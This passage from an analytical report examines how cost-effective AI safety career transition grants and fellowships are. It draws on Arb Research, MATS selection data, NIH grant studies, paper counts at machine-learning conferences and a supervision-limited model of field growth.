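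Overhead makes less difference. If staff time and other costs, including time spent on rejected applications, come to $7,000 per grant, every figure in the table rises by a ninth. People who would have made the move anyway probably find jobs and return their unspent money sooner, so BlueDot's least useful grants may cost less than its average grant.

The formula doesn't include what grantees give up, which can be substantial for someone who leaves a well-paid job. Training can also be expensive in the long run. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* describes a study of American biomedical researchers in which those who took a postdoctoral post earned less over their lifetimes than those who skipped it.

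Displacement is harder to estimate because it depends on where people end up. Openings are limited, so a grantee who gets a job may displace a candidate who would have done it equally well. The field then gains nobody, unless the runner-up finds other safety work. If the grantee is better than the runner-up, the employer gains the difference, which the formula ignores. Someone who founds an organisation displaces almost nobody and may create jobs. An independent researcher doesn't take anyone's job but may use grant money that would have gone to someone else.

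### When a grant only saves time

If every successful grantee would have entered the field eventually, p equals p₀ and the formula gives an infinite cost. This is too harsh, because the field still gets their work sooner. Bryce Cai, for example, thought his grant had saved him several months. It is better in such cases to count years of work:

Cost per additional year = (grant + overhead) / ((p − p₀) × (1 − d) × T + p₀ × a)

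T is the number of years an additional worker stays in the field, and a is the number of years saved for someone who would have joined anyway.

If all 60 successful grantees would have entered the field anyway and each starts six months earlier, the grants add 30 years of work for $6.3 million, or $210,000 per year of work. If only 40 would have entered anyway, and the other 20 each stay for ten years without displacing anyone, the grants add 220 years of work at about $28,600 per year. Of those 220 years, 200 come from the 20 people who would not otherwise have entered, and 20 come from the other 40 starting earlier.

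Ten years may be too long a period to count for people who expect AI to transform the world soon. If only the next three years count, the same grants produce 80 years of work at about $79,000 per year of work, and a quarter of that work comes from people moving sooner than they would have without a grant. BlueDot's willingness to fund such people is therefore easier to defend if the next few years matter most.

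### Estimates from AI Safety Camp and other student programmes

Arb Research estimated that AI Safety Camp costs $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher, with a full range of $6,000 to $60,000. Arb assumed that the camp would have 100 participants a year and that 5–10% of them would become researchers who otherwise would not have joined the field. It then divided the organisers' proposed budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year by the resulting 5 to 10 new researchers.

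That percentage comes mainly from the eight people out of 101 whose publication records suggested a change of career. Arb Research tried to exclude people who would have entered the field anyway, whom a simple yield would count. But it had no comparison group, so it had to guess from each person's history. The camp draws people already interested in AI safety, and some of the eight might have started publishing without it.

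The survey leads to a different estimate. Four of the 24 respondents said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight described it as a nudge in a direction they were already heading. If the camp made no difference to anyone who didn't reply, it converted four of 249 people, or 1.6%. At the same budgets, each new researcher would then cost about $37,000 to $187,000. Twenty-one of the 101 people published for the first time after the camp. If the camp deserves credit for all of them, the cost falls to between $3,000 and $14,000, so the study is consistent with anything from $3,000 to $187,000 per new researcher.

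Arb Research's own range also depends on which budget is paired with which conversion rate. The $6,000 figure combines the smallest budget with the highest conversion rate, but a camp with a fifth of the money might well convert fewer people. The estimate also assumes that the camp does no harm and that its researchers don't displace anyone.

The report compares the camp with LTFF upskilling grants, which averaged $53,000 when converted to a full year. Even if every grant had created a researcher who would not otherwise have entered the field, the camp would still look cheaper or about as cheap. But the camp comes early in a career, and many participants need more training before anybody will employ them. Arb Research acknowledges that programmes at different stages complement each other. If somebody attends the camp, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000, and then receives a $53,000 grant, the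 total is $65,000 to $83,000, though each programme might report producing the researcher for only its own share.

Sam Holton, one of the report's two authors, wrote that he had expected virtually all participants to be on their way into AI safety already, and was surprised to find several clear changes of direction. He guessed that creating new researchers was worth more to the field than giving extra money to established ones. This depends on who pays the new researchers later. If a university or company does, the funder gets years of research for the price of a short programme, but if they come back to the same funder for a salary, that has to be added to the cost.

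Holton later converted the estimate into years of work. He assumed that a new researcher does the equivalent of ten years of research, after adjusting for quality and for the lower value of later work. At $30,000 per researcher, a donor pays about $3,000 for each adjusted year. Holton found this similar to the Center for AI Safety's estimate for its own student programme.

The agreement is weak support for either number, because both depend heavily on assumptions about how long people stay and how good they are. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* describes the Center's model. In a discussion of the paper, a reader who had run the code found an average ability of one and asked where a tenfold factor came from. Whatever its source, a tenfold factor for ability changes the final estimate about as much as a tenfold error in the budget would.

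### Coefficient Giving's 5,500-fold return

Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) gives a much larger figure. It estimates that each dollar granted would produce about $5,500 of social benefit. The round, announced in August, was $13.1 million for 28 organisations that help people into careers with a high social impact. At the estimated rate, it would produce about $72 billion of benefit.

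Very little of this concerns AI safety. Thirteen of the grants support careers across several causes, and the other 15 focus on one or two areas, most often global health and development. Grantees include a training programme for vaccine specialists and a master's course in health economics for African professionals. Most of the money went to fellowships and placements.

The 5,500 is an average weighted by grant size, and staff had modelled about 85% of the grants. They describe the estimates as early and uncertain. The result depends on how many careers a programme changes and how much good each one does. If it costs $50,000 to change a career, for example, a return of 5,500 means the average changed career is worth $275 million. Coefficient Giving doesn't give either number for the round as a whole, so readers can't tell whether the high return comes from cheap transitions or from very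 valuable jobs. The return also can't be compared with Arb Research's $12,000 to $30,000, which doesn't measure the value of a researcher's work.

Staff also found that applicants varied widely in how they tracked their results, and are considering a project to set clearer standards. One of the grants pays for a study of the long-term effects of the ODI Fellowship, which places young economists in the governments of poorer countries.

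The round produced some good evidence about demand. Staff had expected to spend about $5 million and had put the chance of receiving more than 40 applications at 25%, but they received 474. Many of the strongest proposals came from organisations outside the effective altruism network, several of which staff had never come across. This suggests that there were more good programmes to fund than they had thought, though it isn't evidence of what those programmes achieve.

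### Rejected applicants in medical research

Funders of medical research have kept records of rejected applicants for decades, which lets economists compare people who narrowly won a grant with people who narrowly missed one. If a funder accepts everyone who scores at least 75, an applicant with 75 and one with 74 are probably about equally good. With many such applicants, a later difference between the winners and the losers is likely to be an effect of the money. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

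*The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) studied applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2000. Winning a postdoctoral fellowship led to about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%. *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) did the same for the NIH's standard research grants, worth about $1.7 million each. These also led to about one additional publication, but that was an increase of only 7%.

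The two economists think competition between funders may explain why such large grants did so little, since researchers turned down by the NIH can often find other money. The same could happen in AI safety. If BlueDot rejects someone and EA Funds' new Transformative AI Fund then supports them, a BlueDot grant would have made little difference to that person. But the field might still lose people if both funders stopped.

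Publications are a poor measure of whether people enter a field. *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2018) used a closer measure, whether applicants for the same fellowships later won NIH research grants of their own. Among 14,276 applicants from 1996 to 2008, 26.6% of the fellows won one, compared with 16.5% of those without a fellowship.

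This gap of ten percentage points overstates the effect because the fellows had better scores to begin with. After matching them with similar applicants who were not awarded a fellowship, Heggeness and colleagues estimated that a fellowship raised the chance of a later grant by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points. The unmatched gap exaggerates the effect by between a quarter and three fifths, even though everyone compared had applied for the same award.

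A two-year fellowship cost the NIH about $120,000 in 2016. Dividing this by the estimated effect gives roughly $1.5 million to $1.9 million per additional researcher with an NIH grant. Winning such a grant is much harder than getting a job in the field, and the fellowships also paid for two years of research. Still, most fellows either would have succeeded without the fellowship or did not succeed even with it, and the same may be true of people on career transition grants.

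Heggeness and colleagues chose matching because they thought a cut-off comparison would be unreliable. About one in eight applicants received a decision that didn't follow the order of the scores, since NIH staff also considered each institute's priorities and the quality of the training on offer. This is a reasonable objection to Jacob and Lefgren's fellowship study. But matching can also mislead, because staff had read the full applications, while the economists had only scores and basic facts such as age and degree. If staff were good at spotting promise that the scores had missed, some of the estimated effect comes from whom they selected, not from the funding.

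### The people who leave

A study's results depend heavily on whom it follows. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won a standard NIH grant with 623 who narrowly missed one. A near miss raised the chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH system over the next ten years by about 12.6 percentage points.

Yet the near-miss scientists who stayed did better than the winners. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the most cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. One possible reason is that the less determined people had left. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed the weakest winners until the two groups had shrunk equally, and the near-miss group still did better. They concluded that failure itself may have improved some people's work.

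Rejection drove some applicants out, and a funder that followed only those who stayed would miss this and could conclude that it should reject more people. The near-miss group received $270,000 less per person from the NIH than the winners in the first five years but about the same in the next five, so for many who persisted, the rejection mostly delayed their funding.

*The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found no additional increase in publications or citations among Russian medical researchers who won grants, compared with those who were turned down. Combining this result with studies from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark gave a small positive effect. The paper attributes even that to maturation, meaning that the winners already published more often and were on a steeper path before they got the money. Any funder that selects people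 whose output is already rising should expect the same problem in its own results.

### A cut-off comparison at MATS

No AI safety funder appears to have published a comparison of this kind, but MATS already has many of the records needed for one. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme. According to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, a composite score decided which 600 or so reached the final stage. For technical research based on experiments, half the score came from research skills, 35% from technical skills and 15% from soft skills.

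MATS could compare applicants just above and just below the cutoff for the final stage, but this would measure the effect of reaching that stage rather than the effect of the fellowship itself. Only about 120 people received offers. Suppose that one in ten applicants just above the cutoff got in, and that the fellowship raises a person's chance of working in the field by 20 percentage points. The share working in the field would then differ by only two points between the groups, and MATS would need more than 9,000 people in each group to detect that difference reliably.

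The last step is more promising. Each mentor or group of mentors ranks its applicants, offers places to those at the top and puts others on a waiting list. MATS could compare the lowest-ranked people who received initial offers with the highest-ranked people on the waiting lists. It would have to count anyone who later got in from a waiting list as part of the waiting-list group, because those people may be unusually keen or well regarded.

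Some rejected applicants also apply again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the 2026 applicants, about 26%, had applied before. If some of the rejected group get into a later cohort, comparing them with accepted applicants measures the effect of one rejection, which is smaller than the effect of never attending.

Information about the applicants MATS rejected is also missing. The MATS publication tracker has 584 entries, all for fellows. Looking up several hundred of the rejected applicants would take some staff time, but it wouldn't require a new programme or anybody's cooperation.

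### A lottery among borderline applicants

A lottery would give clearer results. A funder could accept the applicants it was sure about, reject the plainly unsuitable ones, and draw lots among the rest. Chance alone would decide who in that last group got a grant, so the funder could compare winners with losers without needing a precise score or worrying about what its staff had noticed in the applications.

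The number of people needed depends mostly on the size of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs approximately

n = 7.84 × (p(1 − p) + p₀(1 − p₀)) / (p − p₀)²

| In the field with a grant | In the field without one | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 11 |
| 60% | 40% | 95 |
| 60% | 50% | 385 |
| 60% | 55% | about 1,530 |

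Very large effects would show up in a small trial. Moderate effects are more plausible, but a single funder would struggle to detect them. At BlueDot's average of $63,000, grants to 95 winners would cost about $6 million, more than BlueDot has awarded in career transition grants so far. If a third of its 84 grants went to borderline applicants, reaching 95 at that pace would take more than three years. Several funders could get there sooner by using the same rules and pooling their results. The $6 million is 0.6% of the AI grants Coefficient Giving expects to make in 2026.

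The funder would have given most of that money to somebody anyway, so most of it isn't an extra cost. The main drawback is that someone staff would have rightly chosen will sometimes lose the draw. This loss should be small if staff can't tell the borderline applicants apart, and they can remove anyone they feel strongly about before the draw.

A funder deciding whether to make more grants mainly needs to know about its marginal applicants, and they are the people a lottery would include. The funder would learn little about the strongest applicants, who never enter the lottery.

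The funder would need to follow both groups for at least a year or two and record whether and when people started work. Otherwise it could mistake a delay for a lost career, or the reverse. It should look everyone up rather than rely on a survey, since rejected applicants have little reason to answer one. If it failed to trace a fifth of the people, it would need about 119 in each group instead of 95, and more if the missing people differed from the rest.

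Even a well-run lottery can overstate the effect of grants if winners displace losers. Suppose a winner and a loser later compete for the same job, and the winner gets it because the grant paid for a good work sample. The results show one more winner and one fewer loser in the field, but the total number of workers is unchanged. To estimate how often this happens, the funder could ask employers how close the runner-up came to being hired and find out where that person went.

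A funder could also start more cheaply by asking every applicant how likely they are to be working full-time in AI safety in two years if it turns them down. It should hide the answers from the staff who make the decisions, so that applicants have no reason to understate their chances. Two years later, it could check what the rejected applicants were doing. If they had predicted a 40% chance on average but 60% were working full-time in the field, the funder would know that its applicants underestimate their chances without a grant.

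## Can funders pick the right people, and does quality fall as numbers rise?

When a programme grows, the people it adds may be weaker than those it already had, depending on how well its staff can rank applicants and how fast the applicant pool is growing.

A hypothetical programme receives 1,000 applications, takes 50 people, and then doubles its intake to 100. Each applicant has a true quality that nobody can see, on a scale where the average applicant is a 5 and the best 50 average 8.

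| | First 50 people | Next 50 people | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ranking, same 1,000 applicants | 8 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Random ranking, same 1,000 applicants | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Perfect ranking, 2,000 similar applicants | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In the first row, the average falls by half a point, but the 50 marginal entrants are one point weaker than the first 50. In the second row, the average doesn't fall because the staff pick at random. In the third row, the pool doubles along with the intake, so the programme still takes the best 5%.

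Real rankings lie somewhere between perfect and random. If quality follows a bell curve and the staff's scores correlate with it at 0.5, the first 50 people chosen average about 6.5 and the next 50 about 6. A poor ranking lowers quality mainly at the start, by letting in weaker people than necessary, and growth then lowers it only a little more.

### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

The most detailed records come from MATS. In earlier years its mentors mostly reviewed their own applicants, but for summer 2026 it scored everyone centrally first. A set of 31 analyses dated 10 May 2026 describes how that went. The analyses have no named author and are not on MATS's website, but they use application records and mentors' ratings that only MATS would have. MATS's *Summer 2026* confirms that there were 120 fellows, 100 mentors and several stages of admission. Some of the analyses' written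 conclusions contradict the tables next to them, most seriously in the part about alumni, so the tables in the other parts are more reliable.

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these numbers:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed a first screen by a language model | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached mentors | 804 | 36% |
| Got a work test, an interview or a ranking | 519 | 24% |
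| Ranked by at least one mentor or group | 189 | 9% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |

The first screen removed only people who clearly fell below a minimum standard. A language model then graded the remaining applications against written rubrics, and most of the cuts were based on these scores. MATS says elsewhere that about 600 people reached mentors, which is close to the 638 in the largest track, which covers research based on experiments.

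MATS also sent mentors some applicants whose scores would normally have ruled them out, which gives a rough look at its marginal applicants. Mentors ranked 11% of the 118 people added this way, compared with 24% of everyone who reached them. The score was informative, but some of the people it would have excluded still impressed a mentor. Another 14 advanced because they did well on a coding test. According to MATS, mentors ranked five of them and none of the 14 lowest scorers who had advanced normally.

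Mentors ranked 189 people for 126 offers. MATS could have grown by half and still taken only people its mentors had ranked, if it had found enough mentors to supervise them.

### Whether scores predict good work

The score predicts fairly well whom mentors will want. If you pick one ranked and one unranked applicant from the experimental track at random, the ranked one has the higher score 82% of the time. MATS points out that this overstates the score's accuracy, because most people with low scores never got the chance to be ranked. Among applicants who reached mentors, the figure is 68%, compared with 50% for guessing.

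Mentors could still be wrong about who will do good research. Anthropic designed a take-home test for some of the applicants, and 87 people took it. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found a correlation of only 0.05 between their application scores and their test results. All 87 had already passed several rounds, so their application scores were close together, which tends to lower a correlation. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.26.

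Mentors also rate fellows during the programme on skill, execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. There were no ratings yet for summer 2026, but MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* covers the three cohorts before it. Information from the applications accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in those cohorts.

Even those figures are too high, because each cohort had only 55 to 67 fellows and the calculation seems to have used five pieces of information about each fellow in the first cohort and nine in the others. With so few people, random numbers in place of that information would have accounted for about 9%, 14% and 17% of the variation. The standard correction for this leaves roughly 0%, 23% and 12%. MATS describes fine distinctions among the top fifth of applicants as "largely guesswork".

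MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that applicants with higher coding test scores were much more likely to get in, but mentors rated them no higher than admitted applicants with lower scores. The correlations between test scores and mentor ratings in the three cohorts were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. MATS took this as strong evidence for dropping the test or giving it less weight.

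This evidence is weaker than it looks because MATS admitted strong coders, along with weaker coders who had other strengths. The weaker coders it admitted were probably better than the average participant at other things, so coding could seem not to matter even if it helps. Any funder that studies only the people it accepted will have this problem. The lottery described earlier would avoid it for borderline applicants. MATS still planned standardised tests of technical skill and research taste (a sense of which questions are worth pursuing) for a later round that closed to applications in September.

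Past publications are a somewhat better guide, at least to future publications. In the two most recent cohorts, the reviewers' score for an applicant's publication record was the best single predictor of whether they published after the programme. MATS warns that its samples are small and that it tested the predictions on the same people whose data it used to make them.

MATS seems able to identify applicants who are very unlikely to succeed, but much less able to rank the good ones. A modest expansion should therefore do little harm to quality, because the next 50 people admitted will be much like the last 50. This reasoning doesn't apply to a tenfold expansion, which would have to include people whose low scores are a good reason to reject them.

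### Mentors' ratings as MATS grew

MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* comes closest to a direct test of falling quality. Its ratings are out of ten.

| Cohort | Completed applications | Fellows rated | Average rating | Rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Not given | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
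| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

The ratings didn't fall, but the number of fellows grew by only 22% between the two winter cohorts, while completed applications grew by 48%. This is like the third row of the first table, except that the applicant pool grew even faster than the programme. We can infer little from this about what would happen if a funder with a lot of new money expanded faster than its pool.

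The ratings are also imperfect because mentors may have different standards, and they may compare fellows with others in the same cohort, which would hide a general decline. MATS found that the four ratings mostly reflect one overall impression of the person.

No funder has published anything similar for career transition grants. The risk could be greater for these grants, because a funder that already accepts half of its applicants, as the LTFF did in 2022 and early 2023, has few strong candidates left to add. It has to find new applicants to grow much.

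### What funders and employers look for

Experienced grantees seemed to do better in Sempere's review of the LTFF. This suggested to him a model in which people first show they can do the work by doing it for free, and then get paid. He added that the model has tradeoffs. One problem is that it favours people who can afford to work for free, when these grants were originally meant to help people who can't.

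Employers look for similar evidence. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, reported that leaders in the field strongly urged applicants to publish their work as projects, blog posts or videos. They also recommended going to events and getting to know people. The managers interviewed for BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* wanted people who could lead work independently, and accepted either years of professional experience or a few impressive projects as evidence.

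According to MATS's interviews with employers, the strongest signal about a candidate is a reference from a trusted researcher who has worked with them. At MATS, references from AI safety organisations predicted whom mentors would rank better than other types of reference did. But they predicted fellows' later ratings only modestly, and most of that relationship disappeared once MATS accounted for other information. Some of their predictive power may come from selectors' trust in them.

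These signals all favour people who are already in the network. Applicants usually need to have been selected for something before they can get a reference from a well-known safety researcher. Later programmes then rely on earlier selections, so one early decision can count several times. Most people who expressed interest in MATS's summer 2023 programme had heard about it through the AI safety and effective altruism communities.

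The scoring system for summer 2026 also favoured relevant experience. MATS multiplied an applicant's research score by 1 if their experience closely matched the work they applied for, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area, and by 0.6 if it was distant. A physicist with a 9 for research would therefore get a 5.4 and fall behind someone from AI safety with a 6.

This discount may be right for a three-month programme, where people have little time to learn a new subject, but it hurts a field that wants experienced outsiders. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' professional experience described entering AI safety as their most complicated career move. A funder could partly make up for the discount by paying for short trials, after which a supervisor can write the missing reference.

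### The pull of easy problems

A funder that picks able people may still steer them toward the wrong work. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who favours theoretical approaches, argues that this has happened to most of the field. He compares his colleagues to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

He gives the example of two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each get a short grant or a place on a programme. Alice works on getting AI systems to reveal what they know even when their sensors have been tampered with. After a few months she correctly sees that she is making no progress, and leaves for governance work. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other, which is easier to start on. He produces some small results and feels he is making progress, so he stays, and funders keep paying him. When this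 happens across hundreds of people, the field fills with people like Bob.

This argument doesn't require anyone to be foolish or dishonest. Wentworth admits that it doesn't show Bob's problem is the wrong one. He assumes that most current research misses the hard problems, and refers readers to other essays for the evidence.

His second argument is that when newcomers face a really hard problem, they flinch and then find reasons to work on something easier. He thinks the field recruits too many ordinary science and engineering students through effective altruism clubs, and that the hard problems need people at about the level of a physics postdoc. He would recruit more physicists and keep them largely separate from the existing community.

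In a later review of the essay, one LessWrong user argued that much of what Wentworth criticises is sensible prioritisation, since people should work on problems where they can make progress. The reviewer also said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. MATS had said in 2023 that its median participant was a master's or PhD student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and that only 10% were undergraduates. Another reviewer found many parts of the essay insightful but thought researchers with good taste can also do great work by following their curiosity, without trying to solve the whole problem.

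Wentworth's selection argument is more convincing than his account of flinching, and it applies to career transition grants. A grantee with six months of funding, weekly updates to write and an employer to impress has good reason to choose a project that will work within six months. BlueDot allows decision dates as milestones, so Alice could meet hers by showing that an approach had failed. But this helps only if BlueDot and later employers value that result as much as Bob's paper.

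Newcomers may also take on their mentors' views too readily. MATS acknowledged this risk in 2023. It required each participant to write a research plan explaining which danger their work addressed and how the work would help. It also invited speakers who disagreed with each other. Some participants changed mentors when their interests changed.

But mentors still define most of the available projects. For winter 2024–25, MATS chose additional mentors partly on its advisers' ratings and partly on whether they would make the research more diverse. A fellow can disagree with a mentor's agenda and still spend the programme working on it. Fellows also have a career reason to work on established agendas, since employers told MATS that they mostly wanted people who could quickly run experiments on them, though many expected to need more people with new ideas within two years.

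### Why larger numbers might still be worth it

If a few people do most of the important work and funders can't tell in advance who they will be, the field may need to try many people. MATS found it plausible that the top one to five participants in its summer 2023 programme would account for most of the programme's impact. According to MATS, mentors the following winter thought 77% of the 56 people they assessed could write a first-author paper for a top conference, but only 16% could found a new AI safety research organisation.

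Suppose that one person in 50 turns out to be outstanding. A funder that supports 100 people will find two on average, with a 13% chance of finding none. If it supports 100 more who are half as likely to be outstanding, it will find one more on average, and the chance of finding none among all 200 falls to 5%. With grants of $63,000, each outstanding person costs about $3.2 million in the first group and $6.3 million in the second. The expansion could still easily be worth it if the third person founds an organization comparable to Apollo Research. It would be worth much less if that person would have entered the field without a grant.

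Larger intakes might also bring new approaches if they include people from other fields, who know different methods. But a programme that doubles its intake and keeps the same referees, mentors and scoring rules will probably get more people like the ones it already has.

### A thousand papers a year

Academic publishing offers a rough test of both views. A project funded by a BlueDot Rapid Grant used a language model to read the titles and abstracts of 55,794 papers and identify those about AI safety. The papers had been accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences.

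| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% |

Most of this growth came from outside the organisations that safety funders usually support. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a link to an AI safety organisation, programme or funder on the project's list. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with available text did, or 16%. The search probably missed some links, especially credits in appendices, but it would have to have missed hundreds to change this conclusion. Across all years, 120 papers credit Open Philanthropy and ten credit the LTFF, although many LTFF grants paid for work that was never meant for a conference.

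So if newcomers are lowering the quality of research, safety funders did not select most of them, and stricter selection at BlueDot or MATS would do little to help. An additional grantee will also usually add less in a subject that hundreds of university researchers already study than in a neglected one.

Over all the years, four topics account for 73% of the 2,328 safety papers:

| Topic | Papers |
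|---|---|
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 657 |
| Training models to behave as intended | 457 |
| Resistance to inputs designed to fool a model | 298 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 286 |
| All 13 other topics | 630 |

There are only 34 papers on scheming and deception, 27 on the theory of how intelligent agents work, and nine on control, which aims to prevent harm from a model that may be working against its users. This looks a lot like the streetlight effect Wentworth describes, because all four leading topics suit a paper with an experiment and a clear result.

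The topics have changed as the field has grown, though. Research on resistance to misleading inputs led from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Tests for dangerous abilities, the monitoring of models, and scheming went from almost nothing to more than 140 papers in total. The totals don't show whether newcomers started the work on these new subjects or followed established researchers into them.

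Conference papers also give a distorted view of what people work on. Much safety research appears in reports, blog posts and papers that are never submitted to a conference. Governance work rarely belongs at a machine-learning conference, which helps explain why the count includes only 26 papers on policy. A low count may mean that a topic is neglected, or just that its researchers publish elsewhere.

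The counts also don't measure quality. The three conferences accepted between 20% and 30% of submissions throughout, so they did not obviously lower their standards. But referees judge whether a paper is sound and interesting, not whether it makes a catastrophe less likely. Some of the growth may also come from researchers who now describe the kind of work they already did as AI safety because the subject has become popular. A language model that reads only titles and abstracts would have trouble detecting this.

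### Whether large fields get stuck

A field can also publish so much that good new ideas get lost. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They suggest that growth might slow a field because readers with too many papers rely on the famous ones they already know, and because new ideas that appear all at once compete for attention, so that none spreads widely.

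Their main measure is whether a paper disrupts earlier work or develops it. Roughly, a paper is disruptive if later researchers cite it without also citing the older work it drew on.

| Papers published in the field that year | Papers that disrupt more than they develop | Papers with a very high disruption score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% |

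The list of leading papers also changes less in larger fields. The correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's rises from 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in one with 100,000. In small fields, papers that joined the most-cited 0.1% typically took nine years to get there. In the largest fields, a paper that didn't get there within a year usually never did, so ideas had little chance to build a following slowly.

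Chu and Evans acknowledge that something other than size may cause these patterns. As fields age, they tend to both grow and settle on their main ideas. Chu and Evans still found an effect of size after accounting for the passage of time, but nobody has tested this by enlarging fields at random. Citations are also an imperfect measure of progress, since a field may keep citing the same papers because they are right.

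AI safety produced about 1,000 conference papers in part of 2026, which puts it near the bottom of this range, where about half of all papers are disruptive. The true total is higher because much of the field's work appears outside conferences. If the number of conference papers doubled every year, as it did from 2024 to 2025, it would reach 10,000 in a little over three years.

But AI safety researchers also have to follow machine learning, where the three conferences accepted 12,249 papers in 2025. Safety papers compete with these for referees and readers, so some of the overload that Chu and Evans describe may already affect them. The theoretical work that Wentworth wants to encourage has a smaller literature and might avoid the overload, which is one point in favour of his separate community.

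Career transition grants add very little to the growing number of papers. If 100 grantees published one conference paper each, they would add about a tenth to the 2026 count, and most grantees publish less than that. Funders have more influence through what they reward. Chu and Evans recommend giving researchers credit for fewer, deeper and more original contributions. A funder could do this by asking each grantee for their single best piece of work, and by counting a well-explained failure on a hard problem as a good result.

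## Can AI safety organisations take in the new entrants?

In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the staff they needed and what kept them from hiring. Most of the technical organisations had plenty of able junior applicants but too few senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can guide only a few newcomers before the guidance gets worse, and extra money doesn't quickly change that.

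AI safety organisations don't have time to train people, so they look for hires who need little supervision. They also can't tolerate many mistakes, so they value references from direct collaborators even more than publications. This puts holders of transition grants at a disadvantage, because they often work alone.

Some larger organisations had a different problem. Their senior staff had room for more juniors, but internal limits on headcount stopped them from hiring.

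John Teichman did all the interviews himself and wrote up his impressions, mostly without saying how many interviewees held each view. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field and talked to few people in governance. Its business is training juniors, and it was raising money for its next programme. The main finding suggests that fellowships produce people faster than employers can use them, and it is credible partly because it is unfavourable to MATS. The conclusion that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring deserves more caution because it favours MATS.

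### How fast can supervised growth be?

Suppose each senior supervises *k* juniors, a share *f* of the juniors become seniors after *T* years, and a share *a* of the seniors leave each year. The number of seniors then grows each year by about

growth = *fk*/*T* − *a*

If *k* stays the same, the number of juniors grows at the same rate.

For example, 100 seniors supervise three juniors each, for four years, and 40% of the juniors become seniors. About 75 of the 300 juniors finish each year, and 30 of them become seniors. If ten seniors leave, 120 remain, which is growth of 20%. These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured them. The result depends a great deal on how many juniors each senior can supervise:

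| Juniors per senior | Growth per year | Time for the field to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | Never |
| 2 | 10% | 7.3 years |
| 3 | 20% | 3.8 years |
| 5 | 40% | 2.1 years |

The field's headcount rose from about 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, or roughly 40% a year. In the model, growth at that rate would require five juniors per senior, which is more than many research leads would want.

Part of the gap probably comes from the headcount, because the 2022 figure for non-technical work seems to have missed many people. The technical figures alone imply growth of about 26% a year, which requires only 3.6 juniors per senior. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese fitted a lower rate of 21% to the technical figures, but he assumed that every organisation had its current staff from the year it began. He therefore counted 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in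 2010, which makes later growth look slower than it was. The 26% may be too high, because his earlier estimate also left out some technical organisations. The true rate could easily lie between the two.

Many of the new staff may also have arrived with experience. The UK's AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, none of which existed in 2022, account for 135 of the 1,100 people. These government bodies could recruit experienced people from the civil service, universities and industry, which the model leaves out. If senior hires from outside the field equalled a fifth of existing senior staff each year, growth would rise from 20% to 40%.

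Juniors may also become seniors sooner than the model assumes. In a field this young, someone with two or three years' experience can lead a team. With three juniors per senior, cutting the training time from four years to 2.4 is enough to produce 40% growth. The worst possibility is that organisations gave people less supervision than they needed, in which case headcount would grow just as fast but the research would later be weaker.

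The model also implies that a field of 1,100 people, with three juniors per senior and growth of 20% a year, would have roughly 370 openings for juniors a year, 206 to replace those who finish their training and 165 from growth. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, and guessed that governance fellowships would add several hundred more. The research fellows alone would number five to seven for each opening.

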